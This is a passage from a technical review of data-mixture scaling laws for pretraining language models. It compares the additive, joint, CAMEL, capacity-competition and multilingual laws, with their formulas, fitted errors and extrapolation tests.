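L = E + 1/(C₁p₁^γ₁ + C₂p₂^γ₂ + … + C_K p_K^γ_K) + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the new term, each domain j contributes C_j p_j^γ_j to a total, and the loss falls as the total rises. A large C_j means domain j is useful for the task whose loss the formula predicts. If only the task's own domain were useful, the term would be a power law in that domain's share. When other domains help too, the term stays finite even if that domain's share is zero, which avoids the problem Ye and colleagues raised with power laws. Each task has its own 5 + 2K coefficients and doesn't have to be one of the training domains.

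*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, explains that in the additive law, the mixture shifts the floor of the loss but not how quickly the loss falls with scale. Switching from one mixture to another therefore changes the loss by the same amount at every model size. In the translation law of Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, a task's share hardly matters in a large enough model.

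The joint law allows both effects:

L = E + 1/(C₁p₁^γ₁ + … + C_K p_K^γ_K) + (a₁p₁ + … + a_K p_K)^g / N^α + (b₁p₁ + … + b_K p_K)^h / D^β

The constants A and B have become functions of the mixture, so the law now has 5 + 4K coefficients. It reduces to the additive law when g and h are 1, every a_j equals A and every b_j equals B, because the proportions sum to 1.

### Why the best mixture depends on scale in only one of them

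Under the additive law, the loss on task i is a function of the mixture plus a function of scale, F_i(p) + G_i(N, D). A developer who cares about several tasks minimises a weighted sum:

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … = [w₁F₁(p) + w₂F₂(p) + …] + [w₁G₁(N, D) + w₂G₂(N, D) + …]

Changing the mixture affects only the first bracket, which contains neither N nor D. The same mixture is therefore best at every scale.

Under the joint law, the effect of raising domain j's share is

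∂L/∂p_j = ∂F/∂p_j + g a_j S^(g−1) / N^α + h b_j T^(h−1) / D^β

where S and T are the sums in the numerators of the last two terms. At the best mixture, the weighted total of these derivatives must be equal for all the domains in use, since otherwise moving some share from one domain to another would lower the loss. N and D appear in that condition, so its solution generally changes with scale. As both grow without limit, the last two terms vanish and the best mixture settles at the one with the lowest floor. If only D grows, the model-size term remains and the mixture can settle somewhere else.

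### Predicting larger models

Shukor and colleagues trained with a constant learning rate, which let them use losses from many points in each run. The table gives our count of the fitting runs and the errors averaged over domains and held-out models.

| | Language | Multimodal | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Fitting runs | 160 | 127 | 95 |
| Model sizes in the fit | 412 million to 1.4 billion | 106 to 932 million | 89 to 531 million |
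| Tokens in the fit | 4 to 46 billion | 20 to 100 billion | 17 to 170 billion |
| Held-out model sizes | 3 billion | 2.3 and 8 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Error, additive law | 1.39% | 0.62% | 2.55% |
| Error, joint law | 1.30% | 0.58% | 2.21% |

The joint law has the lower average error in all three settings, but for language the average is misleading.

| Domain | Additive law, 3 billion parameters | Joint law, 3 billion parameters |
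|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| C4 (web pages) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| CommonCrawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| StackExchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |

The additive law was more accurate on five of the seven domains. Without Wikipedia, by our calculation, its average error would be 0.89%, compared with 1.17% for the joint law. On GitHub, the joint law seems to have overfitted the small runs. It fitted them better than the additive law did (0.54% against 0.65%) but was twice as far off on the larger models. These errors come from only four mixtures, so one unusual run could change the comparison.

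The joint law outperformed the additive law more consistently when there were fewer domains. It had the lower error on all three domains of the 8-billion-parameter multimodal models and on three of the four vision domains. In a separate experiment with four domains of the Pile, its average error on models with 1.3 billion parameters was 0.90%, compared with 1.26% for the additive law. When that experiment was repeated with a learning rate that decays over the run, as developers usually prefer, the errors were 0.54% and 0.76%, respectively. Both laws predicted the loss on synthetic image captions poorly, with errors of about 6%.

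The fitting runs for language used 2.5 × 10^22 operations, about four times as many as training one model with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. Fewer runs may be enough, because Shukor and colleagues found that errors stopped falling after about 10 mixtures with three or four domains and about 20 with six or eight, though they tested six and eight domains at only one model size.

### Predicting new mixtures

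Shukor and colleagues compared their mixture term with earlier laws at a fixed model size of 200 million parameters and a fixed budget of 8 billion tokens. They fitted each formula to 25 mixtures of four domains and tested it on 59 others. The average error was 0.17% for the additive law and 0.33% for the exponential law. The additive law has nine coefficients here and the exponential law has six, but another of Ye and colleagues' formulas also has nine, and its error was 0.31%, only slightly lower than the exponential law's.

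In a similar test across training budgets, the additive law's errors ranged from 0.15% to 0.26% and BiMix's from 0.54% to 2.26%. BiMix did worst on GitHub and StackExchange. Both contain a lot of code, so training on one probably helps with the other, and BiMix cannot represent that.

Dai and Zheng ran a harder test on the 64 models that Liu and colleagues had trained on random mixtures of 17 domains. The additive law's mean relative error on held-out mixtures was 2.21%, against 2.96% for BiMix and 6.99% for the exponential law. The absolute errors of the additive and exponential laws were much closer (0.052 and 0.059), so the exponential law's larger relative error must come mainly from domains where the loss is low. With 17 domains, the additive law at a fixed scale has 35 coefficients per loss, which is a lot to estimate from fewer than 64 runs.

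### Choosing mixtures for large models

Shukor and colleagues used the additive law to choose two mixtures for language models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 150 billion tokens. One minimised the average loss on the seven training domains. The other minimised the loss on OpenHermes, a small collection of high-quality text that was not in the training data. Each mixture gave the lowest loss on its own target, lower than equal shares or the dataset's default proportions. The model trained on the OpenHermes mixture also scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, compared with 30% for the model trained on equal shares and 25% for the one trained on the default proportions.

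This was an extrapolation in mixture as well as in scale. The OpenHermes mixture contained 4.8% books and 1% Wikipedia, both well below the 10% minimum in the fitted mixtures. The law had recommended no Wikipedia at all, and Shukor and colleagues raised it to 1% by hand. They couldn't check the predicted losses because these runs used a decaying learning rate and the fitting runs did not.

For the multimodal models, the joint law predicts that documents mixing text and images become less important as the budget grows, and that larger models need more plain text. At sizes up to 8 billion parameters, models trained on the joint law's mixtures performed only about as well as those trained on the additive law's single mixture. Both did better than models trained on equal shares, mixtures from earlier work or random mixtures.

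### CAMEL

In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang argue that earlier laws extrapolate poorly to much larger models. Their own law, CAMEL, is for mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining in which developers train on a smaller amount of carefully chosen text. Like Ye and colleagues, they assume that each dataset is a blend of hidden domains. If t_hj is the fraction of dataset j that belongs to hidden domain h, the hidden domain's share of training is

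q_h = t_h1 p₁ + t_h2 p₂ + … + t_hK p_K

and the loss is

L = C + sum over h of A_h / (q_h^(a_h) N^(b_h))

The formula comes from assuming that training divides the model's capacity among hidden domains. Every term multiplies share by model size, so a larger model can make up for a smaller share, as in the translation law.

If every exponent b_h were the same, N would factor out of the sum and the best mixture would not depend on model size. When the exponents differ, the terms with large b_h shrink fastest as N grows, and the best mixture shifts towards data that lowers the other terms. This shift depends on differences between the exponents, but the derivation assumes that the exponents are nearly equal and that the hidden shares vary little between mixtures.

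Li, Gu and Zhang fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. They trained models of six sizes on 11 data mixtures each, for a total of 66 runs. The sizes ranged from 12 million to 150 million active parameters (590 million to 7 billion in total). The mixtures contained English, Chinese, code, mathematics and "knowledge" text such as textbooks. One mixture was designed by hand, and each of the others raised or lowered one domain's share by a fifth.

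They then predicted the losses of a slightly larger model. CAMEL had a lower error than the exponential law and the law of Shukor and colleagues, whether they fitted it to 18 runs or to all 66. This tests whether the law extrapolates to a larger model, but not to new mixtures, because the larger model was trained on the same 11 mixtures as the smaller ones. By our count, CAMEL has 36 coefficients for five datasets and five hidden domains, twice the number of runs in the smallest fits.

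The law omits the training budget. Each model first trained for the number of tokens considered optimal for its size, then for 20 billion tokens on the test mixture. Larger models had therefore trained on more text before starting on the mixture, so the fitted effect of N includes the effect of that extra training.

### Allocating runs across model sizes

Most studies train the same number of mixtures at every model size. Li, Gu and Zhang compared this with four alternatives that used the same total compute: more runs on small models, more on large ones, more in the middle, or more at both ends. Putting more runs at both ends, which they call the hourglass, gave the lowest error on the held-out size. This makes sense because the smallest and largest models give the best estimate of how fast the loss falls with size, much as two distant points fix the slope of a line better than two close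 ones.

In their final comparison, they used the hourglass allocation for CAMEL and an equal allocation of runs for the competing laws. CAMEL's reported ability to find equally good mixtures with less than half the compute therefore reflects both its formula and the hourglass allocation, which other laws could also use.

### From loss to benchmark accuracy

A lower loss doesn't always mean better answers, so Li, Gu and Zhang added a second step that predicts accuracy on a benchmark from many validation losses:

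accuracy = c + a / (1 + exp(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + b))

The curve is S-shaped, with accuracy levelling off at very high and very low losses. They fitted it to 80 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different stages of training) and predicted the accuracy of 20 others on 14 benchmarks with low error. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula had more coefficients than there were checkpoints to fit, with a separate weight for each of more than 200 validation losses, and because checkpoints from the same training run tend to resemble each other. To avoid fitting 200 separate mixture laws, they fitted CAMEL directly to the weighted sum of losses inside the exponential.

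They then chose mixtures for a model with 55 billion total parameters and 1.2 billion active parameters, eight times as many active parameters as the largest model in the fit. The table shows weighted average accuracy for four objectives that emphasise different benchmarks.

| Source of the mixture | Balanced | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, ignoring size | 51.4% | 44.8% | 49.7% | 55.1% |
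| Exponential law | 51.9% | 47.9% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Additive or joint law | 52.6% | 49.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| CAMEL | 53.2% | 49.7% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

CAMEL comes first every time, and on the balanced objective it beats the best hand-designed mixture, which scored 49.6%. But its lead over the additive or joint law is always less than one percentage point. We calculate that almost all of that lead on the balanced objective comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where CAMEL's model solved five more. Gains and losses on the other six benchmarks nearly cancel. The results support including model size in the law more strongly than they support CAMEL's particular formula.

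### How much the best mixture shifts

CAMEL predicts that larger models should train on more knowledge text and less mathematics and code. *AutoScale* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the best mixture also changes with training budget, keeping the model at 774 million parameters. They optimised one mixture for 0.3 billion tokens and another for 1.2 billion, then trained with each at both budgets. Each mixture gave the lower perplexity at the budget it was optimised for, with 46.13 against 46.31 at 0.3 billion tokens and 26.97 against 27.09 at 1.2 billion.

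Each mixture did better at the budget it was optimised for, but only by about 0.004 in loss. When *Repetition Mismatch* repeated ordinary training runs with different random seeds, the loss varied by up to 0.0035, so chance could explain much of the reversal. Even if the reversal is real, its effect is small. At the larger budget, where equal shares gave a perplexity of 28.11, the mixture optimised on a quarter of the tokens still achieved about 90% of the available improvement over equal shares.

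Kang and colleagues also give a rule for extrapolating the shift. It assumes the loss is a sum of power laws, b_i n_i^(−g_i), where n_i is the number of tokens from domain i. At the best mixture, one more token from any domain must lower the loss by the same amount, so b_i g_i n_i^(−g_i−1) is equal across domains. If the best amount of domain 2 then grows by a factor m, the best amount of domain 1 grows by m^((1+g₂)/(1+g₁)). The domain with the smaller exponent keeps gaining share because the benefit of each added token shrinks more slowly. In their experiments, web pages gained share this way, while Wikipedia and scientific papers lost it.

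The shift can be slow. By our calculation, with exponents of 0.2 and 0.4, a hundredfold increase in tokens moves the best mixture from 50/50 to about 67/33. But the shift never stops, and one domain eventually makes up almost the whole mixture, whereas the joint law's best mixture approaches a limit. The mixtures predicted by the two laws would therefore differ increasingly for very large runs. Kang and colleagues tested extrapolated mixtures at 3 and 10 billion tokens and beat several other methods, but they caution that this doesn't prove each extrapolated mixture is the best at its budget. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the importance of domains shifts inconsistently with the amount of data, which would make any smooth rule less reliable.

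Other evidence, including the rankings measured by Chen, Murray and colleagues, suggests that small models are often good enough for choosing a larger model's data mixture. *MergeMix* (2026) took a mid-training mixture found on an 8-billion-parameter model and applied it to a 16-billion-parameter model, where it beat a manually tuned mixture, though doubling the size is a mild test. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) cites a proof by Gu and colleagues that the best ratio of factual to web text can shift significantly between small and large models.

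The largest measured shifts involve repeated data. For example, *Repetition Mismatch* found that the best share of Wikipedia text fell by 85 points for its largest model. When the dataset shrank along with the budget, which kept the number of repetitions at each share constant, the best share moved only from 5% to 15%, so most of the original shift came from repetition. But the best share for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, still moved from 20% to 75% with repetitions held constant, probably because the smallest datasets contained too little text for it to learn from.

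Both of Shukor and colleagues' laws assume an endless supply of fresh text from every domain, so neither accounts for repeated data. Their mixture for the lowest average loss contains 17% Wikipedia. At that proportion, we calculate that a run of 150 billion tokens would go through the available articles about once. The additive law gives the same 17% for a run ten times as long, which would go through the articles about 11 times.

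## A theory of capacity competition between domains

Most mixture laws are curves that researchers chose because they fit measured losses. Dai and Zheng instead start with an assumption about the skills that text requires and derive how a model of limited size should divide its capacity between domains. In their law, each domain's loss depends on every other domain in the mixture, but there are only five coefficients per domain.

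### Shared skills and specialised skills

The theory starts from the quantization model, an earlier theory of ordinary scaling laws. That model treats what a language model learns as a long list of separate skills, such as a rule of grammar or a single fact, each of which the language model either has or lacks. A few skills come up very often and most come up rarely. The frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1.

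Common skills lower the average loss most, so a model with room for x skills learns the first x. The skills it lacks then have a combined frequency of x^(−b), where b = α − 1. If b is 0.5, a model with the first 100 skills lacks the one it needs 10% of the time, and a model with the first 10,000 lacks it 1% of the time. If each missing skill adds the same loss c whenever it comes up, the result is a power law:

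L = c x^(−b) + E

When there are several domains, Dai and Zheng give each its own list of skills. The most common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, are at the top of every list and form a shared head. The theory treats the rest of each list, its tail, as completely separate from the other tails. For example, knowing the commands of an obscure software library helps only with code. The theory also assumes that the model is large enough for the whole head, so the domains compete only for the remaining capacity.

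### Dividing the capacity

Let x_i be the number of skills the model learns for domain i. Training then amounts to the following problem, if the shared head is small enough to ignore:

minimise p₁c₁x₁^(−b₁) + … + p_K c_K x_K^(−b_K), with x₁ + … + x_K = N

Here N is the total number of skills the model can hold, which the theory equates with model size. At the best division, room for one more skill must be worth the same in every domain:

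p_i b_i c_i x_i^(−b_i−1) = the same value for every i

Otherwise the model could drop the rarest skill it has learned in one domain, learn a new one in another, and lower its loss. If all the exponents equal b, the solution is

x_i = N (c_i p_i)^(1/(1+b)) / [sum over k of (c_k p_k)^(1/(1+b))]

For exponents that are similar but not equal, Dai and Zheng give an approximation, in which b̄ is a typical exponent:

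x_i ≈ [b_i c_i p_i N^(b̄+1)]^(1/(b_i+1)) / [sum over k of (b_k c_k p_k)^(1/(b_k+1))]^((b̄+1)/(b_i+1))

In both versions, the numerator depends on domain i alone and the denominator sums the demand from every domain. With b = 0.5, doubling p_i multiplies the numerator by only 1.59, so a domain with a small share of the data gets a larger share of the capacity. For example, if two domains are equally difficult and one has 5% of the training data, that domain gets about 12% of the capacity. Fernandes and colleagues found an effect in the same direction for effective parameters in translation.

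The number of domains matters because of the denominator. The table shows our calculation for a domain with 40% of the training data. We assume that all domains have b = 0.5 and the same c, that the shared head is negligible, and that the other domains split the remaining 60% equally.

| Number of other domains | Capacity for the domain with 40% | Change in its loss above the constant |
|---|---|---|
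| 1 | 43% | – |
| 2 | 38% | +7% |
| 3 | 35% | +12% |
| 6 | 30% | +21% |

The domain's share, its data and the size of the model are the same in every row. Its loss rises because two domains at 30% contain more common skills than one domain at 60%, so together they take up more of the capacity. The only sampling proportion in BiMix, the Double Power Law and the translation law of Fernandes and colleagues is the task's own p, so these laws predict no change.

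The size of the effect depends heavily on b. With b = 0.25, going from one other domain to two raises the loss above the constant by only 2%, which would explain why the two-task laws of Fernandes and colleagues predicted three-task losses well. The results of Shaham and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the theory. If Spanish made up half of their training examples, replacing one competing language with fourteen should have raised the Spanish loss above the constant by about 8% with the same b, but they found little difference. Translation tasks with a common source language probably share more skills than the theory allows.

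The formula's predictions also depend on how the data is divided into domains. Suppose a developer relabels half of the web pages as a second domain and gives both halves the coefficients fitted to web pages. Training does not change, but the formula now treats the halves as sharing no specialised skills and predicts a higher loss on every other domain.

### What changes as the model grows

If all the exponents are equal, each domain keeps the same fraction of the capacity at every model size, as in the translation law. If they differ, Dai and Zheng show that in large models domain i's capacity grows as N^((b_min+1)/(b_i+1)), where b_min is the smallest exponent in the mixture. With two domains whose exponents are 0.5 and 1, a model ten times larger has 5.6 times as much capacity for the domain with exponent 1, so that domain's fraction of the total falls by almost half. Most of the extra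 capacity goes to the domain with the smaller exponent because it has a long tail of skills that are still worth learning.

In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang trained a small, a medium and a large model on the same mixture of mathematics and knowledge text. After 2,000 steps, the loss gap between the small and large models was 2.4 times the gap between the small and medium models on mathematics, and 4.3 times on knowledge text. They conclude that the share of a model's capacity used for each domain changes as the model grows.

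That conclusion assumes that the two domains have similar exponents. But in the allocation problem, equal exponents lead to constant proportions, so the measurement is better evidence that the exponents differ. This conflicts with their law, CAMEL, which relies on nearly equal exponents. CAMEL's derivation starts from nearly the same allocation problem, but its approximations also remove the other domains' demand from the formula, so the effect in the table above disappears.

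### Domains that a model learns all at once

Whether capacity divides smoothly between domains depends on the value of skills following a power law. Under c x^(−b), the first few skills in any domain are so valuable that every domain gets some capacity, however small its share. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied a domain without this power law by mixing web text with biographies of 320,000 invented people, in which every fact was equally common.

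A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, recalled almost none of the facts in biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the data. Its recall improved steadily only above 30%. More training didn't help much at low shares. At 20%, accuracy was still close to zero after Gu and colleagues extended the run to 512 billion tokens, by which point each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Model size had a similar threshold. At a fixed share, models below a certain size memorised almost nothing, while slightly larger ones memorised most of the biographies.

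They also explain their results by how a model allocates capacity, which they compare to packing a knapsack. All the facts are equally valuable, so as long as one fact is worth less than the rarest web skill it would displace, the best allocation includes no biographies. Once the biographies' share of the data passes a threshold, many facts become worth learning together. By our calculation, if web text has exponent b, the threshold share falls with model size N roughly as N^(−(1+b)). A larger model may therefore benefit from a domain even if a small model gains nothing from it.

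The same reasoning suggests that discarding data can help, which none of the laws so far would lead us to expect. If the biographies' share of the training mix stays fixed, randomly discarding some of them makes each remaining one more frequent, and Gu and colleagues found that models then memorised more biographies in total. Most real domains probably lie between these two cases, with some skills much more common than others and many facts about equally rare. A smooth power law may fit the average loss on such a domain but miss a threshold for learning the rare facts.

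### Why allocation alone makes the target the best mixture

If a developer cared equally about two domains and capacity were the only constraint, the best training mixture would be 50/50, even if one domain were much harder than the other.

This is because the developer wants to minimize w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, and training at proportions p₁ and p₂ produces the allocation that minimizes p₁L₁ + p₂L₂. When the proportions equal the weights, the two sums are identical, so training already produces the allocation the developer wants, and no other mixture can improve on it. The harder domain gets extra capacity through its larger c and doesn't need extra data as well. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) reaches a similar result in a separate theory of two-domain training, where the limiting training objective equals the target objective when the mixture matches the target, regardless of difficulty.

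Dai and Zheng point out that, in practice, the mixture with the lowest average loss is often far from the target. Allocation must therefore be only part of the explanation. Its effect is also weak. With the earlier example's parameters, training at 40/60 for a 50/50 target raises the average reducible loss by only 0.7%, so a fairly small second effect can move the best mixture a long way.

The second effect can occur without one domain helping another. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on proportions that differ from the test proportions can improve performance in many settings, even when the components are unrelated and there is no transfer between them.

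### Error from seeing too few examples

A model may have room for a skill and still not learn it, because the skill came up too rarely in training. To include this, Dai and Zheng replace the list of skills with a linear regression, a much simpler model whose training they can analyse exactly enough to derive a formula. A skill becomes a pattern of variation in the data, and its frequency becomes the variance of that pattern. The regression keeps the N strongest patterns in the mixture and trains on D samples, using each one once. The loss on domain i is then approximately

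L_i = c_i x_i^(−b_i) + A_i (D p_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

The first term is the error from patterns that the model lacked the capacity to represent. The second is mostly the error from patterns that it had the capacity for but was trained on too few times. During training, the error on each pattern shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the pattern's variance in the mixture, so the regression learns strong patterns quickly and has barely learned weak ones by the end. Summing the remaining errors gives the power law, with a_i = 1 − 1/α_i. If b_i is 0.5, then α_i is 1.5 and a_i is 1/3, so doubling the domain's share cuts the second term by 21%.

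Dai and Zheng call the second term noise. Random fluctuations in training contribute to it, but Dai and Zheng assume this contribution is small enough to treat A_i as a constant.

The sampling term depends only on the domain's own tokens, D p_i, and it moves the best mixture towards domains that need more examples. Suppose two domains have equal target weights and a_i = 1/3, and the first has twice the A_i of the second. By our calculation, the sampling term alone would be lowest with 63% of the data from the first domain. If the capacity term is the same for both domains, it is lowest at 50%, so the best mixture lies between the two. Increasing only the training budget shrinks the sampling term and moves the best share towards 50%, while increasing only the model size moves it towards 63%.

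### Why this is not overfitting

The derivation assumes a single pass over the data, so every token is new and D p_i is also the number of distinct tokens the model has seen from domain i. A larger share therefore always means more new examples, and the sampling term can only fall as the share grows. This distinguishes it from an overfitting term, although both describe the harm from having little data.

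In the earlier Swahili example, the formula treats all 20 passes over the same text as new text. If the developer raises Swahili's share from 10% to 50%, a term with a_i = 1/3 falls by about 42%, even though the extra repetition may well raise the Swahili loss. The formula would need an overfitting term like the one in the Double Power Law to represent that rise.

A developer should sample a domain more if its loss is high because the model has seen too few of its examples, but more sampling makes the loss worse if the model has memorised the few examples there are. Domains with very little text can have both kinds of error at once. A developer who applied this law to such a domain without limiting repetition could increase its share well past the point where its loss starts to rise.

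### What the proof covers

Dai and Zheng prove their formula for regressions in which every domain has at least a minimum share and N is large enough that N^(α_i) exceeds D by a factor that grows with D. They consider the condition on N mild because developers usually increase model size and training data together.

By our calculation, however, the condition also makes the capacity term shrink faster than the sampling term as D grows, until the whole capacity term is smaller than the approximation error that the proof allows in the sampling term. The theorem therefore firmly supports the sampling term but doesn't show that competition for capacity remains noticeable beside it. Evidence for that has to come from real models. In a comparison on 64 language models, the allocation term without any sampling term predicted held-out losses about as well as the additive law.

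The fitted law also has more free parameters than the derived one. In the theory, b_i determines both c_i = 1/b_i and a_i = b_i/(1 + b_i). The fit leaves all three free, so a close fit doesn't confirm the derivation in detail.

### Extrapolating to larger models

Dai and Zheng tested whether the law can choose a mixture for a model larger than any in the fit. In each of two experiments, they fitted the law to runs at one small scale, substituted larger values of N and D, and calculated the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss. They then trained the larger model on that mixture, on the best mixture for the small scale, and on a mixture from the additive law.

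| | Four domains | Seven domains |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the fitted runs | 200 million parameters, 8 billion tokens | 122 million parameters, 10 billion tokens |
| Scale of the test | 700 million parameters, 16 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens |
| Result against the small-scale mixture | lower loss | lower loss |
| Result against the additive law's mixture | lower loss | same loss |

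The four domains were Wikipedia, GitHub, StackExchange and PG-19 (a collection of old books), and the fit used 25 mixtures. The seven domains were those of SlimPajama.

The theory allows runs at a single scale to predict losses at other scales. Because the sampling term depends only on the product D p_i, runs with different shares also show the effect of training on more data. Similarly, the capacity term's response to a domain's share helps determine b_i, which also controls the effect of model size. An additive law fitted at a single scale could not separate the effects of N or D from a constant. These experiments therefore test the theory more strictly than a close fit at one scale would.

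The seven-domain result is more impressive for the compute it saved. The additive law's mixture came from runs at many scales, including the 1-billion-parameter scale used in the test, and Dai and Zheng matched its performance using only small runs. But the additive law recommends the same mixture at every scale, so a fixed mixture did as well as one adjusted for model size. The four-domain experiment is better evidence that the adjustment is useful, because the adjusted mixture beat both fixed ones.

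Both experiments test the choice of mixture, not the accuracy of the predicted losses. Dai and Zheng also don't report repeated runs, which matters because good mixtures often differ very little. By our calculation, the larger runs used about 7 and 25 times the compute of the small ones, a modest increase compared with going from a small experiment to a commercial model.

### When the tails overlap

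Completely separate tails are unrealistic for related domains such as GitHub and StackExchange.

Dai and Zheng argue that such overlap does little harm to the predictions. If a skill is equally common in two domains, moving data from one to the other doesn't change how often the skill comes up, so it doesn't affect whether the model learns it. Shared skills therefore add a nearly constant amount to the loss, which the fitted constant can absorb. To test this, they generated artificial losses in which a random fraction of the tail skills belonged to more than one domain, and fitted the law as if the tails were separate. The error stayed low and steady as the fraction rose to 40%, with or without random noise in the losses.

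This test is reassuring about evenly spread overlap, but real overlap is concentrated in related domains. If a developer replaces some of the book data with data from GitHub and StackExchange, the skills those two domains share become more common, and the argument about a constant no longer holds. The artificial losses also came from the same theory of skills as the law, so the test can't show whether real text follows that theory.

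Assuming separate tails also means that one domain can help another only through the shared head. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite assumption in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* In their regression model, two domains contain the same patterns in different strengths, and the same function determines the right answers in both. They prove that training on a mixture can then make the target domain's loss fall at a faster rate than training on either dataset alone. This requires the second domain to be much richer in the patterns rare in the target, and its dataset to grow at a suitable pace relative to the target's.

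Wu and colleagues also trained language models with 81.5 million parameters on roughly 4 to 20 million tokens of StackExchange, together with text from the other six SlimPajama domains. When the amount of other text grew as the 1.25th power of the amount of StackExchange text, the StackExchange loss fell faster than with either source alone. They saw no noticeable improvement with powers of 0.75 and 1.75. Under their main theorem, the useful powers are below 1, so the experiment supports the general idea but not the predicted range. It still shows that text from other domains can speed up learning when the target has few tokens, which a theory with separate tails can't represent.

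### Fitting the law

The law isn't easy to fit, even though it has few coefficients. Each time the fitting program tries new coefficient values, it has to solve the allocation problem again for every mixture. The fitting error also has many local minima, where a search can get stuck. Dai and Zheng restart the search from several random points, and they acknowledge that the result can depend on the starting point.

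Each x_i depends on the coefficients of every domain, so the program must fit all the domains together. With 17 domains, it fits 85 coefficients at once, whereas a researcher can fit the additive law to one task at a time. The sampling term also becomes infinite when p_i is 0, which doesn't happen in the additive law, so Dai and Zheng have to leave out observations in which a domain has no training data.

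The law may be easier to extend to a new domain than the exponential and additive laws. Each of its coefficients describes a single domain, so the existing ones should remain valid when developers add another, and the allocation problem predicts how much capacity the new domain takes from the rest. However, Dai and Zheng fitted their sets of four, seven and 17 domains separately and didn't test whether coefficients fitted to one set still hold after adding a domain to it.

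## Multilingual language models and the number of languages

Developers of multilingual models often want to add languages, but each new language takes training data and capacity from those already in the mixture. Two studies measure this effect. He et al. simplify the problem by treating whole groups of languages as tasks. *ATLAS*, by Longpre, Kudugunta et al., estimates how much particular languages help each other and adds a separate law for the number of languages, K.

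### Language families as tasks

He and colleagues trained more than 100 models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 23 languages. A scaling law that let every language affect every other would need more than 500 coefficients for those effects alone. They therefore grouped the languages into five families (Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Indic and Sino-Tibetan) and treated each family as one task. They hypothesize that a family's loss depends only on its own sampling proportion, p, regardless of which languages make up the rest of the training data.

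They expect this to hold when languages mainly help others in the same family and every family has plenty of text. The families are only approximate, because four of the eight "Indic" languages, including Tamil and Telugu, belong to the unrelated Dravidian family.

The Romance experiment described earlier was one of four tests of the hypothesis. Each used three families and fixed the share of one of them at 20% or 50%, and all four gave the same result. The law they built on it is

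L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) p^(−γ)

The expression in brackets is the standard scaling law for a model trained on that language family alone. The formula is BiMix with an added term for model size, so a family's share again affects the whole loss, including the floor. When He and colleagues plotted loss against share on logarithmic axes, the lines for different model sizes and training budgets were parallel, which supports a constant γ. The fitted values of γ range from 0.068 for Germanic to 0.131 for Indic. Halving a family's share therefore raises its loss by 4.8% for Germanic and 9.5% for Indic.

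### From two families to five

He and colleagues fitted these exponents to models with 397 million parameters and shares of 25% or more. Most of the runs mixed only two families. They later trained models of two other sizes on all five families in equal shares, in runs which test the law on smaller shares and more tasks. The table compares the loss increases we calculated from p^(−γ) with the measured increases, both relative to a model trained on that family alone.

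| Family | Predicted at 20% | Measured, 85 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 13.7% | 14.5% | 14.2% |
| Slavic | 16.3% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Indic | 23.5% | 26.1% | 27.3% |
| Germanic | 11.6% | 14.2% | 13.4% |
| Sino-Tibetan | 19.2% | 18.3% | 21.6% |

The predictions are close, but nine of the ten are too low. One possible reason is that five families compete for capacity more than two do, as Dai and Zheng's theory predicts. The errors are too small to show whether this is the cause, and they don't grow steadily as the share shrinks. At 7.9% Indic, the formula predicts an increase of 39%, and the increase was about 41% in both models.

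### Proportions from an 85-million-parameter model

He and colleagues used the law to choose proportions for runs of 50 billion tokens. One objective was the sum of the five families' losses. The other divided each family's loss by the loss of a model trained only on that family, so that families with high losses didn't dominate the sum.

| Objective and model | Equal shares | Temperature 2 | Natural shares | Chosen by the law |
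|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, 85 million parameters | 10.974 | 11.012 | 11.025 | 10.969 |
| Normalised sum, 85 million parameters | 5.912 | 5.950 | 6.017 | 5.895 |
| Normalised sum, 1.2 billion parameters | 5.946 | 5.970 | 5.982 | 5.904 |

The law's advantage over equal shares on the plain sum is 0.001 per family, which could easily be chance. Its 0.7% advantage on the normalised sum for the larger model is more convincing.

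Under the normalised objective, each family's best share is roughly proportional to its γ, which the law treats as the same at every model size, so this objective can't show whether the best mixture changes with size. Under the plain sum, the best mixture can change. Refitting at 1.2 billion parameters lowered the recommended Romance share from 24.6% to 20.7%, but the mixture from the small model reached a similar total loss. This supports reusing proportions on a model 14 times as large.

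The law leaves out the amount of unique data, U, and He and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets may need an overfitting term. Training on their chosen mixtures didn't test this because, by our calculation, it never completed a full pass over the text of any of the 23 languages.

### How ATLAS counts data

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues ran 774 experiments for *ATLAS*, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 training languages. They predict the loss on one target language at a time. Their law has the standard form, with an effective amount of data in place of D:

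L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

D_eff = S(p_t D; U_t) + τ₁ S(p₁D; U₁) + τ₂ S(p₂D; U₂) + τ₃ S(p₃D; U₃) + τ_other S(p_other D; U_other)

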